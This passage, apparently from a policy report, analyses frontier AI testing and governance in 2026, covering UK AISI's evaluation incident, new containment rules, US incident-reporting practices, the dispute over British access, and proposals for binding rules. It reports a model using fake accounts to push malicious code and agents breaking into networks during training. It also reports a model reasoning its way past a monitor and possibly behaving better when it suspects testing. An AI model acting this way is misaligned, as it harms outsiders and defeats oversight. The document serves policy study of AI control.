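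Investigators disagree about why Anthropic's newer models behaved much better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the competing explanations as improved training and awareness of being tested. In its September analysis of its own incidents, Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but it found that such reasoning had declined across its released models and tentatively credited changes in training. Järviniemi and colleagues reply that the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs.

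Anthropic has the advantage of knowing how it trained the models, but it also benefits if training is the explanation. The British position is more cautious and doesn't rule out better training. Settling the matter would take tests that the newer models can't recognise as tests, or evidence from their ordinary use.

The findings weaken the case for relying on a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour. Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in one of the company's incidents, because the model had reasoned its way to the conclusion that the attack was harmless.

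### New rules at the institute

In August, UK AISI announced that staff would have to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. It planned finer controls on which parts of the internet an agent can reach, monitors that can flag or block an action as it happens, and checks that a task is solvable by the intended route. Its other evaluations already had such network controls, so the change mostly extends them to the cyber ranges. On 1 October the institute published an update on what it had changed and what remained to do. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reported a stricter rule under which future evaluations would run without internet access.

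Real-time monitoring is probably the bigger improvement. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Help Net Security that detecting an incident after the fact "will not be enough", and the three days before the July alert support his view.

### The American practices for incidents

Later in October, CAISI, the NSA and the American cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of models. ExecutiveGov reports that the practices cover AI agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine an operator's rules, controls or safeguards. The agencies built on NIST's guidance for cybersecurity incidents and on CAISI's experience testing frontier models.

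American officials had begun this work before the summer's incidents. In slides from May, NIST proposed to start with two projects, one of them on attacks against AI systems. The October practices instead cover attacks by AI systems.

The agencies grouped the practices into five stages, which are easier to follow beside what happened in London.

| Stage | What the practices ask for | UK AISI in July |
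|---|---|---|
| Preparing | Readiness before an incident happens | Had not prepared for agents targeting outsiders |
| Detecting | Watching for unexpected activity | Relied on general security monitoring |
| Responding | Shutting down the unwanted behaviour | Ended all runs within an hour of the alert |
| Recovering | Confirming containment before agents resume work | Stopped related tests and planned new controls |
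| Reporting | Notifying the government | Told GitHub and affected people, then published |

By this measure, the institute did worst at the two stages that come before an alert and fairly well afterwards.

ExecutiveGov reports only that a developer should notify the "government", without naming an office or a deadline. That is more direct than the Hiroshima code's wording but much looser than the European code, which names a recipient and sets fixed deadlines. A developer with a testing agreement would presumably call CAISI first, though CISA is the more natural contact if an agent has entered someone's network.

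In July, the maintainer and GitHub most needed a quick warning because they could still have accepted or spread the code. A government agency can help find and warn such people, but if a developer tells only the government, those people remain exposed while officials decide what to do.

The practices are voluntary, and they are guidance for frontier developers. A national institute would have to choose to follow them itself.

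### Realistic tests and contained ones

A sealed test can make a model look weaker than it is, because testers who block every difficult route in advance learn little about what a determined attacker could do with it. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may also act differently than it would in a real network, as Astra illustrates. UK AISI learned about Mythos 5's willingness to deceive strangers from a test that involved real strangers. The institute's earlier simulations had not prepared it for anything so severe.

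But one of the institute's two reasons for open access is weaker than the other. Agents that need to download tools can do so from a short list of approved sites, with no way to post messages or open accounts. Imitating a real attacker is harder under such limits, since real attackers do trick people. Testers could use recruited volunteers, who would know that someone might try to deceive them and could be a little more suspicious than usual. That loss of realism seems acceptable, because the alternative is to experiment on people without their consent.

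In Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA*, the writer Ava Callegari proposes a middle course. Testing would begin with simulated networks and copies of real services, then move to monitored environments with approved destinations and decoy data. Agents would reach outside systems only in exceptional cases, with a list of permitted targets and a person approving certain actions. UK AISI's new controls take a similar approach. Such testing takes longer because someone has to build convincing copies and watch the agents, and a developer waiting to launch may not want to give testers a few more weeks.

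Containment can also fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic found its own three incidents only by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. Irregular, the security firm that supplied the environments, later traced its customers' disclosures to one faulty scenario. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* therefore argues that evaluators should record the exact set-up of every run. If a fault turns up months later, they can then work out which runs it affected and whom to warn.

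## The dispute over British access and the proposals for binding rules, autumn 2026

While UK AISI was making its tests safer, it could no longer count on getting the newest models to test. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until American officials had seen them. The institute resumed testing the latest models in October. By then company heads, an American senator and the British government were proposing their own plans for checking frontier models, some of which would replace voluntary cooperation with legal requirements.

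### September and October, in order

In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been among the very few bodies to see Mythos and Fable before their launch, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026). Three months later Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations. It said it was working with the American government to extend access to more partners in the United States and abroad as soon as possible, according to Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting.

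The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld the model from the institute. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the report in the Commons. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, replied that AI posed risks to national security but "could be the source of solutions to keeping us safer", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

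Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, gave a parliamentary committee a fuller answer in a letter that month. Anthropic had said at the release that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. De Zoete added that the institute still saw some of the world's most capable models early and had tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. On this account, the institute had no less access to Mythos 5.1 than any other foreign organisation. The letter doesn't establish whether Anthropic or Washington decided to limit access to the United States.

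On 24 September, two days after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, Politico reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office. It cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official, both anonymous. The official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

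That last remark is hard to reconcile with the institute's early test of Astra, which OpenAI had released only three weeks before. The policy may have set the order of testing, allowing British testers access to a model once the Americans had finished. Or it may have been newer than the official implied.

A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately respond. The British government said only that the institute "continues to work closely" with Washington and the companies. The timing was embarrassing for Burnham, who was in New York that week to propose "a single set of global principles and standards" for AI, with a leading role for the institute. President Trump called worldwide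 regulation of AI a "globalist scheme".

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request and that American developers could again share models with the institute before release. Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately comment, according to a Reuters summary in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said in a speech at Imperial College London that the institute was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". He described weeks of work with the American government and the companies "to retain access", as quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*.

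| Claim | Who stands behind it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 before its release | The institute's director, in a letter | Confirmed |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to wait for American tests | Politico's two anonymous sources, then a British official speaking to Bloomberg | Well reported, but neither the White House nor the companies had confirmed it in these reports |
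| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of that request | An inference in the press | Plausible, unconfirmed |
| The White House dropped the request | The Telegraph | Reported |
| The institute is testing new models, including Gemini 4 Argon | The minister, in a public speech | Confirmed |

The minister's example, Gemini 4 Argon, shows that the institute was testing a new model. But Gemini is a Google model and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so the example doesn't show that those two companies had resumed giving the institute access. OpenAI's later account that the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release is better evidence that OpenAI had.

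Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico story and the Telegraph's. The real gap was probably longer, because the institute had already missed Mythos 5.1 when the Politico story ran. The institute was also partly responsible for the gap. It had paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations after the July incident and could resume most of its testing only in the last days of September, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Even with a copy of Mythos 5.1, it might not have run the most important tests.

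### What access by goodwill is worth

Very little changed legally in September. The institute had no right to Mythos 5.1, and the White House reportedly sent only a request. But three months earlier the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models within hours, so the company had reason to take a request seriously. Enikos says the companies had to choose between disappointing the British testers and displeasing the White House. Of the two governments, only the American one could take their products off the market.

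This outcome fits fairly well with the wording the companies accepted in Seoul, which mentions home governments and then other bodies those governments "deem appropriate".

Narayan acknowledged the weakness, saying that a country that relies on another's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express. The newspaper adds that ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. Official British statements said that access had been "retained" but did not say what had threatened it.

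Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation could let the institute compel companies to share models. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the government answered that expert regulators should regulate most AI systems where people use them (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). A law compelling companies to share models usually works by setting conditions for selling in the country. Anthropic had not offered Mythos 5.1 to anyone outside the United States, so there were no British sales to put conditions on, and such a law would have been weakest in the case that caused the dispute. It would do more for models on general sale, where the company could lose customers.

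Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make the institute useful in ways that don't depend on early access. They want it to help British testing firms become trusted suppliers, partly through its free Inspect software, and to lead research on subjects like how to identify and trace AI agents. This is sensible as insurance, but it wouldn't replace early testing, since a firm that buys access on the open market also sees a model only after release.

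The best argument on the other side is that the arrangement recovered. Neither government let the disagreement last, and the institute published the Zero Energy results seven weeks after the reported reversal. British officials insisted throughout that the two countries were working closely, and they may have been right. The relationship survived the quarrel, which counts in its favor, but it still depended on private talks whose terms nobody has published.

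### Plans that leave the companies in charge

Five days after the Politico story, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House accord. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

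1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering hacking, biology and chemical threats, and keep the model from breaking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended.
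4. An independent committee of the board oversees the teams and receives the auditors' reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and committed to the steps whether or not that happens.

The auditor in the third layer checks whether the company's controls work, not what the model can do, so the job is narrower than the outside testing governments had been asking for since Bletchley. A company with a very dangerous model could pass if its monitoring were excellent. Still, the emphasis on controls is reasonable, because the summer's incidents were largely failures of control. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's summary of the month, reports that on 20 September an automatic kill switch failed and a model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it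 by hand. An auditor who tested the switch beforehand might have caught the fault.

National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord has no penalties, supervising agency or certification, and doesn't say who the auditors are or what they must test. The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* sees some of this as a strength. Companies can choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, might be able to punish a company that breaks a public promise. Cato's main complaint is that the accord doesn't settle when officials may step in, on what grounds or with what tools, so the government has made almost no promises of its own.

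The second plan in this group came from the companies. In mid-September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to CNN reporting summarised in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He proposed an American-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers and is supervised by a federal agency.

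The comparison matters because that authority can fine brokers and bar them from the industry. An AI body without those powers would be closer to a shared laboratory. As of September, the talks had not produced a public decision on whether the body would have such powers, or on whether developers outside the three companies would have to join. Musk suggested instead that competing companies test one another's models before release. Rivals have the skill and a strong motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them, and a developer would have to show its newest work to competitors.

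### Technical practice for the training stage

AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) on the day of Narayan's speech. It argues that progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, especially because dangers now appear during development, before release. The institute wants to work out better practices with developers and other technical bodies, including CAISI, and hopes that these could later inform formal standards. It says it "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

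The advice on training is a shift for the institute, which until 2026 mainly tested nearly finished models. A pre-deployment evaluation can't catch an agent that breaks into someone's network during training, as OpenAI's agents had done in July, so the advice is an attempt to prevent such break-ins. It also doesn't require developers to hand over a model, which must have been attractive that month.

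The American agencies' ten voluntary practices for incidents, published four days later, cover the same stage and add a definition that the British and European texts could use. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a "control incident" is one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules or human oversight, and a "near-miss" is an event that came reasonably close to one. If an outsider tricks an agent into misbehaving, the agencies treat the action as instructed, not as the primary cause of a control incident. They also ask developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in their surroundings, and to start or resume work only when leadership is satisfied with the risks.

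OpenAI went further for its own training runs. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day before the accord, it argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards.) Ideally, the documents would become safety cases, structured arguments backed by evidence like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those industries do.

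By November OpenAI had put some of this into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before outsiders get it. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's standards. These measures are real constraints, but the decisions "may be reviewed" by OpenAI's internal advisory group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the people who require the documents and the people who write them belong to the same organisation.

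### Plans for legislation

Some of the companies' leaders want more than this. OpenAI wants CAISI to lead federal testing of the most advanced systems. Amodei has gone furthest in public. In September he called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, and proposed outside evaluators with permanent access to companies, common safety standards among frontier developers, and coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. Sam Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed the call. Zuckerberg disagreed, arguing that companies already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace.

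In November Amodei turned this into an outline for a law, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It has five central elements:

- mandatory risk assessments
- outside testing
- evaluators placed inside the companies
- a government power to block risky training
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one

Amodei opposes a general pause. He treats the five elements as a minimum that others can add to, and he opposes a federal law that would broadly override state AI laws. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. He would ask everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, but the shorter wait fits the company's general view that a single firm shouldn't slow down much by itself.

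The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that companies influence one another, since a good practice at Anthropic helps it recruit and rivals then copy the practice. He objects that Anthropic's best practice is still "woefully inadequate", so a race to match it would not make the industry safe enough, especially while everyone also races to build superintelligence. A legal floor based on what Anthropic already does would have the same fault. The power to block training is the part of Amodei's proposal that would go well beyond current practice, since no American official has a published procedure for doing that.

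On 7 October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed that NIST write standards for AI systems capable of catastrophic harm. Government and independent experts would test these systems continuously, and independent auditors would verify that developers met the federal safeguards before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Developers would have to give testers the access they need and report dangerous hacking capabilities, failed safeguards and loss of control over agents. Cantwell also wants common standards with allies and an emergency channel to China, modelled on the Cold War "red phone". The framework is an outline, and senators left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package.

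The Trump administration also moved a little toward binding rules. Its new AI task force announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. But the reporting practices that the agencies published a week later were voluntary, and it isn't clear what would happen to a company that failed to report an incident.

British ministers have proposed rules on incidents before rules on testing. Narayan promised amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals and utilities. The amendments would cover "identifying and reporting on serious incidents and near misses", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. He told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but for now this is only advice, because no British official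 can enforce it against a developer. Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026) also quotes him as promising to "legislate wherever necessary".

California and New York have already legislated. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires incident reports within 72 hours and is due to take effect in January 2027. Neither law requires developers to submit unreleased models for government testing. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report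 on the Californian law, that how the state applies it will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. This is one reason preemption matters, since a federal law could replace the only binding American duties with weaker ones.

### The Manchester Compact

In a speech on 30 November titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI could be near a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and will use it to seek a Manchester Compact covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. On the day of the speech, his office published AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham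 from AI Security Institute* (2026). It was the second time in three months that the institute had entered a political argument by letter.

Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. One argument for that order is that Britain has no major frontier developer of its own, so a purely British law would reach few of the important decisions. Companies would also find it harder to avoid rules shared by several large markets. The G20 includes both the United States and China, unlike the Bletchley session on testing.

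Seeking a compact that Trump will accept takes time and will probably weaken its content. He had dismissed worldwide regulation two months earlier, and an agreement that needs his consent is unlikely to give foreign testers a right of access to American models. "Checks" could mean anything from a government evaluation to an audit by an auditor the company chooses, as under the accord. If the compact adopts the second meaning, Britain will have used its presidency to get other countries to endorse what six companies had already promised.

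### Should testing be compulsory?

| Proposal | Is it compulsory? | Who would test or check? | Could a government stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No | An outside auditor the company chooses | No |
| Industry standards body | Not settled | The body itself | Not settled |
| UK AISI's best-practice paper | No | The paper sets no duty | No |
| Cantwell's framework | Yes | Government and independent experts | Audits would have to confirm the safeguards before release |
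| Amodei's plan | Yes | Outside testers, some of them inside the company | Yes, risky training |
| Manchester Compact | Depends on the agreement | "Independent checks", not yet defined | Not among its announced subjects |

Voluntary cooperation has had mixed results, which both supporters and opponents of binding rules can cite. The deepest cooperation so far came in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic opened their safeguards to two governments without any law requiring it. But eight of the twenty Seoul signatories still had no safety framework ten months after the deadline, and voluntary access ended in September, reportedly at the White House's request. A legal duty would make the most difference in cases such as developers that never agreed to testing, and little difference for companies that already provide more than a law would require.

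The most common objection is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, described Amodei's November plan that way. In September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had made a related complaint about Amodei's request for a narrow exemption from competition law, which would let frontier developers agree on safety standards. Ferguson was "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted such an exemption while lobbying for new regulation. He thought it could look like "moat digging", Fladgate reports.

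Ferguson's point is strong against the industry body but weaker against a statute. Three leading companies that jointly decide what counts as a safe model could easily decide that a newcomer's model doesn't, and an exemption would remove the usual remedy. Under a statute, legislators set the test and a court can review it. Amodei's support for a power to block training counts against Sacks's charge, because that power would affect his own company first. Self-interest could still be part of his motive, since a firm with a large testing team can absorb a 90-day wait more easily than a firm with a single product, even under the same rule.

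Compulsory testing need not overwhelm smaller firms. The computing for a test often costs little, and a typical successful run on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, cost a few hundred dollars. The larger costs are the staff who build the tests, whom the government would pay, and the delay, which the developer would bear. Most existing rules also spare small companies by design. The European safety duties start at 10^25 training operations, and California's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

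Carla Baker of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, who supports incident reporting, warned the British government against "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness". Britain has no major frontier developer of its own, so the greater risk is that foreign companies launch there late or not at all.

### Who should do the testing?

Everyone in this dispute agrees that the company shouldn't be the only judge, but they disagree about who else should be. Supporters of the accord prefer private auditors because companies can hire them quickly and a government can't delay a launch by keeping them busy. However, the companies choose the auditors, and the accord doesn't define independence, whereas the European code requires evaluators whose conclusions the company can't control. Private testers' mistakes can also spread, as when one faulty scenario from the security firm Irregular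 led to disclosures by several of its customers.

Government testers, by contrast, can use secret knowledge about weapons and intelligence, and they don't rely on a developer for income. But they answer to ministers, and they make mistakes too, as UK AISI's July incident showed. They are also short of staff. The European unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began.

Amodei's evaluators inside the company would address the problem of limited time, which neither kind of outsider has solved. A tester who arrives 30 days before launch sees one version of a model, while an evaluator based permanently at the company can watch the model change during training. These evaluators may come to see the company's problems as its staff do, but rotating them and having someone other than the company employ them would reduce that risk.

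### May a government stop a release?

The June order rules out a licensing regime in the United States, but in practice officials made Anthropic withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to limit a third. In August CNBC reported that the government was also deciding which organisations could receive restricted models from both companies, under a programme called Gold Eagle. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* notes that the White House called participation voluntary and that CNBC's sources disagreed. Altman told his staff in June that such an arrangement was "not our preferred long term model", according to The Information, as cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

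The current disagreement is mostly about rules. Amodei wants a statutory power and Altman dislikes the government picking customers, but both object to decisions made without a published test. The administration benefits considerably from keeping the process informal, because it can act within hours and never has to defend a standard in court. Informality is useful in an emergency but much less useful for routine decisions.

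The European Commission has the clearest legal power to keep a model off the market, but by early December 2026 it had only asked questions. An unused formal power may restrain companies in much the same way as an informal power that officials use often, although companies can appeal against only the formal one.

### Should one country's test count in another?

In effect, the American official argued in September that American companies' models should go through American tests first. The stated worry was that a model that can break into networks becomes more dangerous with each copy, and that American systems needed repairs before anyone else had one. Nobody in Washington argued that British results were poor. The worry is a fair reason to test in the United States first, for which a few weeks would normally be enough, but it doesn't justify a permanent rule, since British hospitals and utilities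 are exposed to the same model.

The British government answered that "these risks do not stop at national borders", and would like common standards so that countries can accept each other's test results. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reported in the week of the dispute that OpenAI and Anthropic had made a similar appeal when they urged governments at the UN Security Council to work together. Companies have an interest in common standards because one widely accepted test would cost them less than several separate ones.

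In the joint tests of 2024, a single period of access served two governments, which is the saving the companies want. But the two institutes ranked o1 and Claude differently on hacking, so neither government could safely have relied on the other's result alone. Pooling access while keeping two sets of tests would save most of the time and still give each government a second opinion.

It would also require the two countries to trust each other with the same model at the same time, although in September one of them reportedly wanted to go before the other. Cantwell's framework includes allied standards and shared information, but the White House accord does not mention foreign testers, and Hassabis's standards body would be American-led. A British institute could take part in either by invitation, which is roughly its position before the dispute.
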